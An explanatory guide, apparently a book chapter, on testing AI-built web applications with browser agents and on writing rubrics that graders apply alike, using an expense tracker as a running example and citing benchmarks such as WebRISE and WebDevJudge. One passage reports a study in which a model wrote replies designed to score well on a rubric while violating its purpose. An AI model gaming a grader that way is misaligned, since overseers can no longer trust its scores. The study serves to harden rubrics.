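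Part of the problem was that the checklists were incomplete. They covered about 80% of the items on ordinary functions in a checklist written by people, but only about half of the items on unstated constraints, such as not letting two people book the same room at the same time. Any item an agent didn't test counted as a pass, so gaps in the checklist led to missed faults. When Kong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the human checklist, its recall rose to 63.4%, so it still missed more than a third of the faults it had been told to check for.

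The agents also mistook short loading delays for faults, which should happen less often if they wait for the page to settle. They tended to pass an item when they had seen no clear evidence either way. Making an agent stricter or more lenient overall wouldn't fix both problems, because the first fails features that work and the second can pass features that don't.

The agents did best on applications for managing data, where the result of an action is usually a visible change in a record or a number. The expense tracker is this kind of application. They did worse on search and user-generated content, where they had to judge whether something was relevant. An agent got no credit for finding a real fault that wasn't on the human checklist, so the figures may somewhat understate what the agents found. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and current ones probably do better.

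### A filter in a closed menu

Suppose an expense tracker keeps its category filter in a menu behind a small funnel icon. The agent sees the form, the three expenses and the "Delete" buttons, but nothing that looks like a filter. It reports that the tracker has no filter, just as it would if the filter were really missing.

A tester can separate the two cases by treating the first report as a failed search and trying again:

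```text
before each try: open a new profile and add Lunch, Bus and Coffee

try 1: let the agent look for the filter as usual
       if it finds none, record "not found", not "missing"

try 2: have it open every menu, tab and unlabeled icon,
       scroll to the end, and list the controls again each time

try 3: search the code for anything that selects expenses by category
       tell the agent which control should start it, and try again
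```

Every try starts with three expenses because some trackers hide the filter while the list is empty. Stopping after three tries is a reasonable choice rather than a standard. The verdict then depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent selects Food, and the page shows Lunch, Coffee and 16.50 | Pass |
| The agent selects Food, and the list or total is wrong in two fresh runs | Fail: broken |
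| The code can filter, but no control on the page starts it | Fail: unreachable |
| The agent has tried every control, and the code has no filter | Fail: missing |
| Anything else, such as a menu the agent couldn't open | Untested |

When the agent reports that a filter works or is broken, the record should include the action it took and the page before and after. When it reports that the filter is missing, the record should list every control it tried. The code can support a verdict that the filter is missing or unreachable, but it can never justify a pass.

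If a tester repeats a check and gets different results, it should record an intermittent fault instead of keeping the better result. For example, a filter might work in one run and show the wrong total in another.

Counting untested items as failures penalizes the application for the agent's mistakes, but leaving them out favors applications that are hard for agents to operate. When the agent can't open a menu, a short script or a person can click the same icon. If the menu opens, the agent caused the problem, and the test can continue from there.

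## Telling visual failures from behavioural ones

Once a tester has ruled out a mistake by the agent or script, a failed check can be either visual or behavioural. In a visual failure, the page looks wrong although the underlying state is right. In a behavioural failure, an action has no effect or the wrong effect on the state. At least for a single application, good visual results are weak evidence of correct behaviour, and vice versa.

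### How far looks and behavior come apart

*WebRISE* gives each page a score for appearance, based on its layout, its text contrast and a model's rating of the screenshot. Pages that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B built from Markdown descriptions scored 80.8 out of 100, slightly above the average of 77.9 for the 14 models. But they passed only 15.5% of their transitions, compared with an average of 50.8%. Many of them probably got little further than their opening screen, since they reached only 20% of the required states.

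This model is an extreme case, since every other model passed at least 41% of its transitions with Markdown descriptions. Models that make better-looking pages do tend to make pages that work better. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. The correlation between appearance and transitions, calculated from the published Markdown scores, is about 0.13 for all 14 models but 0.55 without this one.

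The relationship between aesthetics and usability is weaker for individual applications than for models' averages. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues scored both qualities in applications that 17 models built for 369 requests. The correlation was 0.85 across the models' average scores but only 0.36 across the applications. Squaring these figures shows that one score can account for 72% of the variation in the other across models, but 13% across applications.

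A made-up example shows how averaging hides the difference. Each of three models builds two trackers, and each pair of numbers gives aesthetics first and usability second:

| Model | First tracker | Second tracker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | 70, 70 |
| B | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |
| C | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |

The models' average scores for appearance and usability have a correlation of 1. Across the six individual trackers, the correlation is 0.45, and within each model the better-looking tracker is the less usable one.

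With 369 applications per model, this effect is strong. If a model's scores typically vary by 15 points from one application to the next, chance will move its average by only about 15 ÷ √369, or 0.8 points. The models' average aesthetics scores range from 32.3 to 59.1, so averaging removes most of the variation between applications but keeps the differences between models. It also removes much of the error in the scores. That error weakens the correlation across individual applications, so the true correlation there is probably somewhat higher than 0.36.

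Even on average, a model's aesthetics and usability do not always match. GPT-5.6-Sol came first in aesthetics but sixth in usability, and MiniMax-M3 was close to average in aesthetics but last in usability.

An earlier result points the same way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IWR-Bench*, a benchmark first released in 2025, gave models a video of someone using a real website, along with the site's images. The models had to rebuild the site as one HTML file, and an agent then repeated the actions from the video. GPT-5 did best of 28 models, with 64.25% for visual fidelity and 24.39% for functional correctness. The two scores are:

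- functional correctness = successful actions ÷ all actions
- visual fidelity = average similarity to the original, over selected screens that successful actions reached

The visual score therefore leaves out every screen the agent failed to reach. The tasks have about nine actions each, so 24.39% is roughly two successful actions, and the first may just be opening the page, as in the published example. Much of the 64.25% probably comes from the opening screen.

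Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in their rebuilt websites. The top models scored 0.71 to 0.79 for image similarity on matched screens, but only 23% to 52% of the actions succeeded. The size of the gap means little in either study because similarity and success rates are different units, but pages that resembled the original still failed at about half of its actions or more. Agent errors probably explain little of the *IWR-Bench* result, since three students who watched the agent test 100 pages found only three cases where the agent was at fault.

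### Following a change from the click to the screen

A click on "Delete" should change first the stored expenses, then the DOM and finally the screen. A tester can look for the first point in this chain where the expected change is missing:

```text
before the action: save the stored data, the DOM and a screenshot
perform the action with an ordinary pointer click
wait for the page to settle, then save all three again

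compare each pair with the change that the request calls for
start looking for the fault at the first one that is wrong
```

Here, "right" means that the result matches the request, not just that something changed:

| Stored data | DOM | Pixels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The button has no working handler, or something blocked the click |
| Right | Unchanged | Unchanged | The handler saved the change but didn't redraw the page |
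| Right | Partly right | Match the DOM | One part of the page didn't update, such as the total |
| Right | Right | Unchanged or unreadable | Styling hides the result, or another element covers it |
| Right | Unchanged | Right | The result is on a canvas, so this is normal |
| Unchanged | Right | Right | The row left the page but not the stored list, and may come back |
| Wrong | Matches the stored data | Match the DOM | The handler's logic is wrong |
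| Right | Right | Right | The check is wrong or ran too early |

The table gives likely causes because different faults can leave the same evidence. Diagnosis can be hard even when it is known that something went wrong. For *VideoVIBE*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded people using generated web applications, verified 6,338 failures, and turned some of them into about 1,700 multiple-choice questions. Each model received the video and the source code, was told that something had gone wrong, and had to choose the kind of failure. Gemini-2.5-Flash did best of the 13 models, with 64.5 out of 100.

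A system of several agents raised this to 71.7. It first makes a diagnosis from the video, then looks for evidence against it in the code and in enlarged parts of the video frames. It changes the diagnosis only if the evidence for another is strong enough and a separate reviewer agrees. This is also a sensible way to use the table, because the code can explain why a failure happened but can't show that it did.

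One of their examples also shows why the tester needs evidence from both before and after the action. A reading application looks fine until the user fills in a form and clicks "Begin Reading". A dialog then opens over the existing text and makes it unreadable.

### A banner over the "Add" button

Suppose the expense tracker has a welcome banner fixed to the bottom of the window. In a wide window the banner sits below the form, but on a phone it covers the "Add" button, and the page is too short to scroll the button out from under it. When the user taps "Add", the stored data, DOM and pixels all stay the same, as they would if the button had no handler.

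Narrow screens are a common cause of layout failures. In *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026), a study of generated pages in different browser environments, 88.3% of the incompatible cases affected the layout of the whole page. Many of these pages kept their desktop layout on a phone-sized screen.

The result of the test depends on how the script clicks. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the checks that the tool makes before each action. For an ordinary click, the element must be visible, still and enabled, and no other element may be in the way. A tester can bypass these checks, with very different results:

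```js
const add = page.getByRole("button", { name: "Add" });

// three alternatives, each tried on a fresh page
await add.click({ timeout: 3000 });  // times out: the banner is in the way
await add.click({ force: true });    // clicks the banner; nothing is added
await add.dispatchEvent("click");    // bypasses the pointer; Coffee is added
```

The first version gives the right result, and Playwright's error message helps identify the cause. The second makes a styling fault look like a button that doesn't work. The third hides the fault completely, as would any click injected from inside the page. People who write test scripts often add such a bypass when an ordinary click keeps failing, but they shouldn't, because the click may be failing due to a real fault that the bypass would hide.

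A test that uses other actions can miss the banner even without a deliberate bypass. When Playwright fills in a text field, it doesn't check whether something covers the field. It doesn't check before a key press either, so a script that presses Enter in the amount field may add Coffee without clicking the button. This shows that the form works from the keyboard, but not that someone can tap "Add" on a phone.

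To confirm the cause, the tester can hide the banner in a copy of the page and click again. If Coffee appears, the banner was blocking the button. The cause is visual, but it stops the user from adding an expense by tapping the button.

### A total in white on white

In the next version of the tracker, deleting Coffee under the Food filter correctly changes the total from 16.50 to 12.00, but the total is white text on a white background. An assertion about its text passes. An assertion that the total is visible also passes, because Playwright counts any element as visible, even a completely transparent one, if it takes up space and the styling doesn't set its visibility to hidden.

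A simple test is to crop both screenshots to the area of the total. If the total in the DOM changes from 16.50 to 12.00 but the two crops are identical, the user can't see the change. This also catches a total that is hidden behind another element.

It doesn't catch pale gray text, which changes a few pixels but is still hard to read. For that, the tester can calculate the contrast:

- contrast ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) ÷ (*L*₂ + 0.05)

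*L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter color and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ratio ranges from 1 for white on white to 21 for black on white. *WebRISE* bases part of its visual score on the minimum ratios in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which are 4.5 for normal text and 3 for large text. The calculation can go wrong when the background is a picture or belongs to a different element, so the crops are still useful.

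This is a visual failure because the tracker calculates the total correctly and puts it in the right place. It is also serious, since the user asked to see the total.

### A stored expense that never appears

Now suppose the handler for "Add" puts Coffee in the stored list but never calls `draw()`. The screen still shows Lunch and Bus with a total of 15.00. The user may think the click failed and try again. If the form still contains the entry, the second click adds another Coffee to the stored list. When the user next changes the filter, the page redraws, both Coffees appear, and the full total rises to 24.00.

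If the tester can read the stored list, one click is enough to find the fault. Otherwise, the tester can select Food and then All, which makes the page redraw. If Coffee appears only after the redraw, the tracker had stored it. The original check still fails, because the user shouldn't have to change the filter to see a new expense.

In this case, a browser agent may click "Add" several times and then report an unresponsive button and duplicate expenses as separate faults, although the missing redraw causes both.

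This failure is behavioural, even though the stored data is right and only the screen is wrong. The application's state includes the rows and total that it shows, and these are out of date. Changing the colours or layout would not put Coffee on the list.

### Counting each fault once

If the banner stops a tester from adding expenses on a phone, the tester can't test filtering or deletion either. Recording a bad layout, a dead button, a missing filter and a missing delete function would count one fault four times.

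The following rule avoids this. Record the fault at the earliest point where the chain breaks, list the failed checks that it explains, and count it once under the most important requirement that it violates. To find out which checks it explains, repair the fault in a copy of the page and run them again. Anything that still fails has another cause. The record for the banner might look like this:

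```text
fault 1:      the banner covers "Add" at a width of 390
cause:        visual
evidence:     an ordinary click fails; with the banner hidden, it works
consequence:  the user can't add an expense by tapping "Add"
also blocked: filter, deletion and total at this width
counted:      once, under "The user can add expenses"
```

If the total still doesn't update after a deletion in the repaired copy, the cause is behavioural (fault 2). The repaired copy is only for diagnosis, so the original page gets no credit for what the copy can do.

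If the list and the total are both out of date because of one missing call to `draw()`, there is one fault. If each needs its own update and both updates are missing, there are two faults, although the screen looks the same. When the tester can't tell which from the code, it's safer to record one fault with two symptoms.

### Which failures are most common

*WebRISE* sorts failed transitions into four groups, using its contracts to decide what should have happened:

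| Group | What goes wrong | Example in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A necessary control or path is missing | There is no filter |
| Execution | The control exists, but using it has no effect | "Delete" does nothing |
| State and logic | The action works, but the result is wrong or incomplete | Coffee disappears, but the total stays at 16.50 |
| Feedback and boundary | The page mishandles errors, loading or empty states | Submitting an empty form adds a blank expense |

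State and logic errors were the most common failures for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, followed by feedback and boundary failures. In one state error, cropping a picture in an image editor undid an earlier rotation. In another, the user hid a layer in a list, but the layer stayed visible on the canvas. State and logic errors were also the most common on the 50 hardest tasks, although missing controls and poor feedback made up a larger share of failures there than on the 50 easiest.

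Dai and colleagues likewise attribute most of the unresponsive controls in their scientific demonstrations to missing event-driven logic rather than rendering problems.

The ranking depends on what the researchers count, though. *WebRISE* groups failed transitions, so an ugly page that works adds no failures. In *VideoVIBE*, Xu and colleagues also counted visual faults, and found that problems with motion and visual hierarchy were the most common, ahead of broken features and wrong state changes. Neither paper weights failures by severity, so in *VideoVIBE* a clumsy animation counts as much as a lost expense entry.

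The groups also describe symptoms more reliably than causes. In a messaging application, the user selected several conversations and tried to delete them, but they stayed on the screen. *WebRISE* treats this as an execution failure and concludes that the deletion didn't take effect. But the DOM and the screenshots would look the same if the application had deleted the conversations and failed to redraw the list. To tell these cases apart, the tester would have to read the stored data or make the page redraw.

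### A polished game that crashes

People can disagree about which application is better even when the tester knows exactly what is wrong with each. Liu and colleagues compared scores from *WebCraftBench* with human votes on pairs of applications built for the same request. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the human vote went against the scores only once. In that pair, one application had a polished, coherent design but crashed when the player entered the main game, while the other looked sparse but had a working Sudoku. The person voted for the polished application, although the working one had the higher score.

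The benchmark's argument is that someone who asks for a game wants to play it, and only one of these applications allows that. The crash also prevents the user from reaching anything after it, so good graphics on the opening screen can't make up for it.

The person's choice is also defensible. A crash may take one line to fix, whereas a sparse design could take much longer to improve, so the polished version might be a better starting point for someone who plans to keep working on it. The person may also have cared more about the design, or they may never have started the game and compared only the two opening screens. Six annotators later reviewed all the votes and corrected careless ones but left this one unchanged, so an accidental click is less likely. The review doesn't show whether the voter or the annotators saw the crash, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the vote alone can't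 show how the person weighed looks against function.

When a benchmark and a voter disagree, the benchmark correctly identifies which application works, but the vote still records which one that person preferred, even if the reason was poor. Researchers could tell whether voters had judged appearance or function by asking them separately which application looks better and which one works, and by recording whether they reached the main task.

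## Writing rubric items that different graders apply alike

A rubric is a list of requirements, called items, that a grader judges one at a time. The grader can be a person or a model. One question about how a page looks and another about how it functions already make a small rubric. An item is good if all careful graders would give the same verdict on it for the same page.

### How much a rubric changes agreement

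Li and colleagues measured this while building *WebDevJudge*. They took pairs of web applications that different models had built for the same request. Two annotators with a background in software engineering judged 100 pairs without a rubric, using both applications in each pair and choosing the better one or calling a tie. Li and colleagues then wrote rubrics by hand for 50 pairs, and two annotators judged those pairs with the rubrics as a reference. A third annotator judged the same 50 pairs using rubrics written by a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

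| Whose choices match | Pairs | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators and the site's original voters, no rubric | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators, human-written rubric | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Third annotator with model-written rubric, and the labels from the human-written one | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Even without a rubric, the two annotators rarely chose opposite winners. They disagreed on 35 of the 100 pairs. If "ties left out" means dropping every pair that either annotator called a tie, the whole-number counts that give 91.3% agreement include at most six opposite choices. On the other 29 or more pairs, one annotator chose a winner and the other called a tie. With the human-written rubric, this happened on only two or three of the 50 pairs. The rubric mostly helped annotators agree on whether a difference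 was large enough to matter.

The improvement from 65% to 92% is much too large to be chance, but the rubric may not explain all of it. The guidelines for the main annotation also required people to state a preference whenever they saw an important difference. Li and colleagues don't say whether this rule already applied to the 50 pairs, or whether those pairs came from the original 100. The experiment also measured overall preferences, so it can't show which wording makes an individual item reliable.

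Writing a rubric by hand took about 20 minutes, not counting research, so Li and colleagues used model-written rubrics for the rest of the benchmark. Agreement on a sample from that part was 89.7%.

### What an item contains

Suppose the request for the expense tracker is this:

> Make an expense tracker. I want to add expenses with a name, an amount and a category, filter them by category, and delete them. Show the total of the expenses listed.

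One item for deletion could look like this:

```text
requirement:     deleting an expense removes that expense and no other
starting state:  Lunch, Bus and Coffee added; only Food expenses on view
action:          delete Coffee, then show every category
result:          the list contains Lunch and Bus, but not Coffee
evidence:        the list before the deletion and after the last step
also accept:     any label or icon, a confirmation step, any row order
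```

The starting state matters because some faults appear only in certain situations. Suppose an expense tracker takes an expense's position in the filtered list and deletes whatever is at that position in the full list. It deletes the right expense when no filter is on, but can delete the wrong one when a filter is on. If the rubric item doesn't specify the starting state, one grader might test deletion on the full list and pass it, while another tests it with the Food filter on and fails it.

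The action states a goal rather than a series of clicks, so it works on any layout. The result describes what the grader should see, with the expected rows worked out in advance, so graders don't each have to decide what a correct deletion looks like.

The evidence line ensures that graders judge an item from the same evidence. Without it, one model might pass the item because the delete function in the code looks sensible, while another looks at a screenshot and can't tell whether deletion works. This item's evidence line requires both to see the list from before and after the deletion.

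The last line covers harmless differences. It can't list every valid design, but it shows graders how much freedom the item allows. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found that adding representative examples and context to a rubric brought human and model scores closer together, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement. The study covered essay scoring and instruction following, but the same trade-off probably applies to grading web applications. A practical compromise is to put the variations allowed for every item at the top of the rubric instead of repeating them in each item.

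### Five properties to check

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, because the same model gives different scores when its rubric changes. They check each item for five properties. Their rubrics are for text replies, but the properties carry over to the tracker:

| Property | Poor item | What goes wrong | Better item |
|---|---|---|---|
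| Atomicity: the item measures one behavior | "Deleting an expense removes it and updates the total" | Coffee disappears but the total doesn't change, and one grader passes the half that works | Separate items for the list and the total |
| Internal consistency: its conditions don't conflict | "The total matches the expenses on view and never changes when the user filters" | No tracker can do both | "The total matches the expenses on view" |
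| Observability: the grader's record is enough to judge it | "The tracker erases deleted expenses from memory" | The page doesn't show what is in memory | "A deleted expense doesn't return when the user changes the filter" |
| Operational conditions: the grader knows what passes and what fails | "New expenses appear quickly" | One grader accepts a two-second wait and another doesn't | "A new expense appears within one second" |
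| Clear scope: the item's limits are definite | "The tracker rejects invalid amounts" | Graders disagree about −5.00, which could be a refund | "The tracker rejects an amount made of letters" |

Whether a grader can check an item depends on what the grader is given as well as on the item's wording. A person using the expense tracker can tell whether a deleted expense reappears, but a model given only one screenshot of the opening page can't.

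Writing atomic items means deciding how finely to split a requirement. Roy and colleagues merge two similar criteria only if no reply could do well on one and badly on the other. This test is useful for web items too. A tracker can remove Coffee from the list without updating the total, so the list and the total need separate items. Taken literally, though, the test would also separate an expense's name from its amount. It makes sense to stop splitting when a more detailed verdict wouldn't be useful.

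Roy and colleagues have three models vote pass or fail on each of the five properties. A high score doesn't guarantee that graders will agree. Rubrics from CritiQ, an earlier method, passed an average of 4.40 of the five checks, but agreement between judge models was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Rubrics from another method, AgentEval, passed only 3.38 checks but reached 0.58. The checks help find bad wording, but the only way to know whether graders apply an item alike is to have two of them use it to grade the same pages.

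Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. Roy and colleagues had a model write replies meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. On average, 46.4% of these attempts got a high score and were confirmed as violations by a second model. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a small check, people confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the second model reported.

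One type of rewrite explicitly rules out a tempting but insufficient reason to pass an app. For the tracker's filter, the item could add that having a category menu isn't enough. Another type replaces an abstract quality with something a grader can observe. Roy and colleagues limit each rewritten criterion to 150 words, with a main definition of at most 60, so that the extra clauses don't make it unmanageable.

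### Organizing items as a tree

The rubrics in *WebDevJudge* are trees. Each starts with three branches, and a grader judges only the items at the ends, called leaves. For the tracker, part of a tree could look like this:

```text
intention
    the page lets the user record and review expenses
static
    entry form
        a field for the name
        a field for the amount
        a way to choose the category
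    a line for the total
dynamic
    basic
        the user can type an amount
    complex
        adding an expense puts it in the list
        choosing Food hides the Travel expenses
        deleting an expense removes it from the list
```

The intention branch covers the purpose of the page, the static branch covers its visible parts, and the dynamic branch covers what it does. Basic interactions take one simple step, such as typing in a field, while complex ones take several steps or change the application's state. Every leaf gets a yes or no, and these results are combined up the tree into a pass rate for each branch.

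The main advantage is that failures are easier to diagnose. If the static items pass and the complex ones fail, the tracker probably has the right controls but faulty logic. The tree also makes gaps in the rubric easier to notice, such as a category field with no item that tests filtering.

The branches overlap, though. A tracker with no amount field fails a static item, a basic item and probably a complex one for the same reason. The trees also average about 30 leaves, of which 15.6 are about static parts, 10.6 about dynamic behavior and 3.6 about intention. A tracker whose buttons do nothing could therefore get more than half of the score unless behavior is given more weight.

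### Yes-or-no items compared with scales

Li and colleagues also tested how different guidance affects model graders. One version had 13 general criteria, such as "error handling" and "aesthetic appeal", each with a scale from 1 to 5. The other used the trees. The grader either scored each application separately or compared the two directly. These are the shares of preferences that matched the human labels, leaving out ties:

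| Model | Separately, scales | Separately, tree | Compared, scales | Compared, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 53.4% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.7% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Average of all eight models tested both ways | 64.4% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

When grading one application at a time, all eight models did better with yes-or-no items than with scales. When they compared two applications, the guidance made little difference on average, and they did about as well with no criteria. This is probably because a grader has to decide what a 3 or a 4 means when scoring a single application on a scale, but only has to see which is better when comparing two.

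The nearly ten-point advantage of separate grading probably overstates the effect of using yes-or-no items. The trees were specific to each request, whereas the scales were the same for every application, so the improvement may come partly from better questions. The human annotators also used these trees to choose their labels, which gives a model with the same tree an advantage in matching those labels.

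Results from other kinds of tasks are mixed:

- *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared people's and models' verdicts on research reports. On an agreement measure from 0 to 1, they scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Much of this difference could be arithmetic. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.
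- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on whether agents use software tools correctly, recommends keeping a middle verdict. When its researchers converted every middle verdict to yes or no, the ranking of judges changed almost completely. But they always converted it to the correct answer, so judges that had often been unsure moved up. This shows that the middle verdict carries information about uncertainty, but not that three levels make judges more accurate.
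- *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared numerical scales and found that people and models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10.

Yes-or-no items are better for the tracker's behavior, because the total after a deletion is either right or wrong. A grader that can't tell should say so instead of giving half a point. Some visual requirements also have a definite answer, such as whether the text has enough contrast. Overall attractiveness has no yes-or-no answer, so a direct comparison or a short scale makes more sense.

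### Where items come from

The first source of rubric items is the request. Each phrase that asks for something should lead to at least one item, which should quote or point to that phrase. For example, "filter them by category" gives one item for the list, and "the total of the expenses listed" gives another for the total while the filter is on.

The second source is what users expect without saying so. In *MiniAppBench*, Zhang and colleagues look for facts that people take for granted, such as that a week has seven days or that a falling object follows Newton's laws. A calendar with eight-day weeks is wrong even if the user never mentioned the length of a week. Past failures are also a good source of items. Zhang and colleagues had people examine applications built for 200 sample requests, and used the recurring problems to write general guidelines and separate instructions for each subject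 area.

Models can draft items from both sources. For *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues had three models independently write a checklist for each request. One of the models merged the drafts by majority vote, and human experts checked the result. This produced 5,088 criteria for 369 requests, an average of 13.8 per request, with a range of 2 to 77 depending on how much detail the user gave. Functions account for 2,706 of the criteria, content for 1,447 and appearance for 935.

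Majority voting removes many odd ideas, but it can also remove a good item that only one model wrote. It also keeps any assumption that all three models share. The models may write items that favor the kind of application they would build, which is a concern here because all three were among the 17 models under evaluation. Human checking helps with these problems, especially if the checker starts from the request instead of the drafts.

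### Requirements that nobody asked for

Liu and colleagues don't allow criteria that add requirements to the request or prescribe how to implement a feature. These rules are fair to the application, but applied strictly they would leave very few items for a vague request. By contrast, more than half of the requirements in *WebRISE* are not stated in the request.

Models sometimes invent requirements when they write tests. For the WebDevJudge-Unit test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote tasks with expected results, and people tried them on real pages. Li and colleagues classified the 223 tasks that people couldn't complete. About 19 of these (8.5%) failed because the task itself was flawed. In one, the expected result of scrolling through a chat was that the user would be logged out. Another involved hovering over a chart on a page that didn't need one. A grader who followed these tasks literally would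 have wrongly failed the applications.

For each unstated item, the author can write one sentence about what would go wrong for an ordinary user without it. An item requiring that clearing the filter bring back the other expenses is easy to defend, because otherwise the user couldn't see them anymore. An item requiring a dark mode isn't easy to defend, because the user can track expenses just as well without one.

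Keeping expenses after the page reloads is a harder case. Someone tracking a month's spending needs it, but someone adding up the costs of one dinner doesn't, and the request could come from either. The fair solution is to add storage to the request before any model sees it, or leave it out of the rubric. Adding it only to the rubric would test whether the model guessed the grader's preference.

### Accepting equivalent designs

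Graders can disagree about even a reasonable requirement if its wording is too specific. In one example from *WebDevJudge*, an item required a rating row with the label "Demonstration" and a set of stars. The page had a rating row labeled "Presentation" instead. The instructions were to accept equivalent features even if the text differed. Human graders passed the row, but a language model and a browser agent marked it as failed.

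The people's verdict makes sense if the row's purpose is to rate how well someone presented something. It would be wrong if the user needed the exact word "Demonstration", perhaps to match a paper form. The item should therefore say which words matter:

```text
literal:   the page has a row labeled "Demonstration" with stars
better:    the user can rate how well the speaker presented the work
accept:    "Demonstration", "Presentation" or a similar label;
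           stars, numbers or a slider
exception: if the request gives an exact label, the page must use it
```

A general instruction to accept equivalents isn't reliable enough by itself. In another example, GPT-4.1 accepted an equivalent category, but DeepSeek-R1 and the browser agent UI-TARS-1.5 didn't. Listing a few acceptable versions in the item leaves less to the grader's judgment.

An item can also allow too much. Sorting an expense tracker's list by category makes the Food expenses easier to find, but it isn't filtering, because the Travel expenses are still in the list. An alternative is equivalent only if the user can achieve the same result with it.

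### Three poor items and their repairs

The following items look reasonable, but two careful graders could give opposite verdicts on the same tracker:

| Poor item | Why one grader passes it | Why another fails it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The filter works well" | Choosing Food hides Bus | The total still includes Bus | Use separate items for the filtered list, its total and the return to the full list |
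| "The tracker handles bad input properly" | It ignores an amount of "abc" | It doesn't explain why it ignored the amount | "After the user tries to add an expense with the amount 'abc', the list and total stay the same. A message is optional" |
| "Each row has a clear Delete button" | A trash-can icon does the same job | The icon doesn't have the word "Delete" on it | "The user can delete Coffee, and the other expenses remain. Any control is acceptable" |

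In the first row, the graders noticed different parts of the filter. In the second, they saw the same behavior but applied different standards. The author has to choose one standard and write it down. Here the weaker one is easier to defend because the request doesn't mention error messages. In the third, the item describes a particular button, but the user only asked for a way to delete expenses.

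### A rubric for the expense tracker

The rubric below has ten items. The tester starts each item from a fresh copy of the page. Unless the table gives another starting state, the tester then adds Lunch (12.00, Food), Bus (3.00, Travel) and Coffee (4.50, Food), with no filter on. As evidence, the tester records the list and total before and after the action, with a screenshot. Graders accept any labels, icons, layout, row order and currency format unless an item rules them out.

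| Item | Action | Pass if | Also accept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an expense | On an empty tracker, add Lunch | The list contains Lunch with the amount 12.00 | A form, a dialog or an editable row | Request |
| 2. Show the total | None | The total is 19.50 | "Sum", "Spent" or a similar label | Request |
| 3. Filter by category | Show only Food | The list contains Lunch and Coffee, but not Bus | Buttons, tabs, a menu or a search field | Request |
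| 4. Total the filtered list | Show only Food | The total is 16.50 | A separate, clearly labeled total for all expenses | Request |
| 5. Clear the filter | Show only Food, then every category | All three expenses are in the list | "All", "Clear" or a second click on Food | Unstated |
| 6. Delete an expense | Delete Coffee | The list contains only Lunch and Bus | A confirmation step or an undo message | Request |
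| 7. Delete under a filter | Show only Food, delete Coffee, then show every category | The list contains only Lunch and Bus | The same as for item 6 | Request |
| 8. Update the total after a deletion | Delete Coffee | The total is 15.00 | A short animation before the final number | Request |
| 9. Reject letters as an amount | Try to add Tea with the amount "abc" | The list and total don't change | An error message, a disabled button or a field that refuses letters | Unstated |
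| 10. Make the total legible | None | The contrast ratio is at least 4.5, or 3 for large text | Any colors | Unstated |

The three deletion items distinguish between different faults. A tracker that removes Coffee but doesn't update the total after a deletion passes item 6 and fails item 8. A tracker that uses an entry's position in the filtered list to delete from the full list passes items 6 and 8 but fails item 7.

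The three expenses also prevent a false pass on item 9. A tracker whose "Add" button does nothing would not accept "abc", but the tester also couldn't add Lunch to create the starting state. The tracker therefore gets no credit for input checking.

Before grading with the rubric, two graders should try it separately on a correct tracker, several with planted faults and several with harmless changes. When they disagree, they should compare their evidence before changing the wording. They should revise the test procedure if they saw different results, and the item if they saw the same result but judged it differently.

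### Five verdicts

Yes and no aren't enough when the grader couldn't perform the check. The following five verdicts separate what is wrong with the application from what is missing in the test:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The evidence shows the required result | After the deletion, the total is 15.00 |
| Fail | The result is wrong, or the page has no working way to perform the action | After the deletion, the total is still 19.50 |
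| Blocked | A fault already recorded under another item prevents the check | "Add" doesn't work, so the tester can't check the filter |
| Not applicable | The item has a stated condition that this page doesn't meet | An item about canceling a confirmation, on a tracker that deletes without one |
| Could not test | The tester or the tools failed, or the evidence is unclear | The agent couldn't open a menu that may work |

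All ten items in the tracker's rubric apply to every tracker, so none of them should get "not applicable", even when a required feature is missing. A tracker without a filter fails item 3, and the filter items that depend on item 3 are blocked.

Roy and colleagues also recommend stating when a criterion applies, but in their example, a reply scores 0 when the criterion doesn't apply. This does no harm when both replies in a comparison get the same 0, but on a checklist for one application, the 0 would look like a failure.

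The grader can choose a verdict in this order:

```text
if the item has a condition that the page doesn't meet: not applicable
if the tester can't create the starting state or perform the action:
    if a fault recorded under another item is the cause: blocked
    if a full search finds no working way to do it: fail
    otherwise: could not test
if the evidence doesn't show the result clearly: could not test
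if the result matches the item: pass
otherwise: fail
```

In *WebRISE*, the closest outcome to this "blocked" is "skipped".

Blocked checks are common enough to need their own verdict. In WebDevJudge-Unit, pages couldn't complete 223 tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute 15.2% of these failures to an unmet prerequisite. In one case, the tester couldn't select a quiz answer because the page had failed to import the quiz. Recording only "fail" would suggest that the answer buttons were broken, although the tester couldn't try them.

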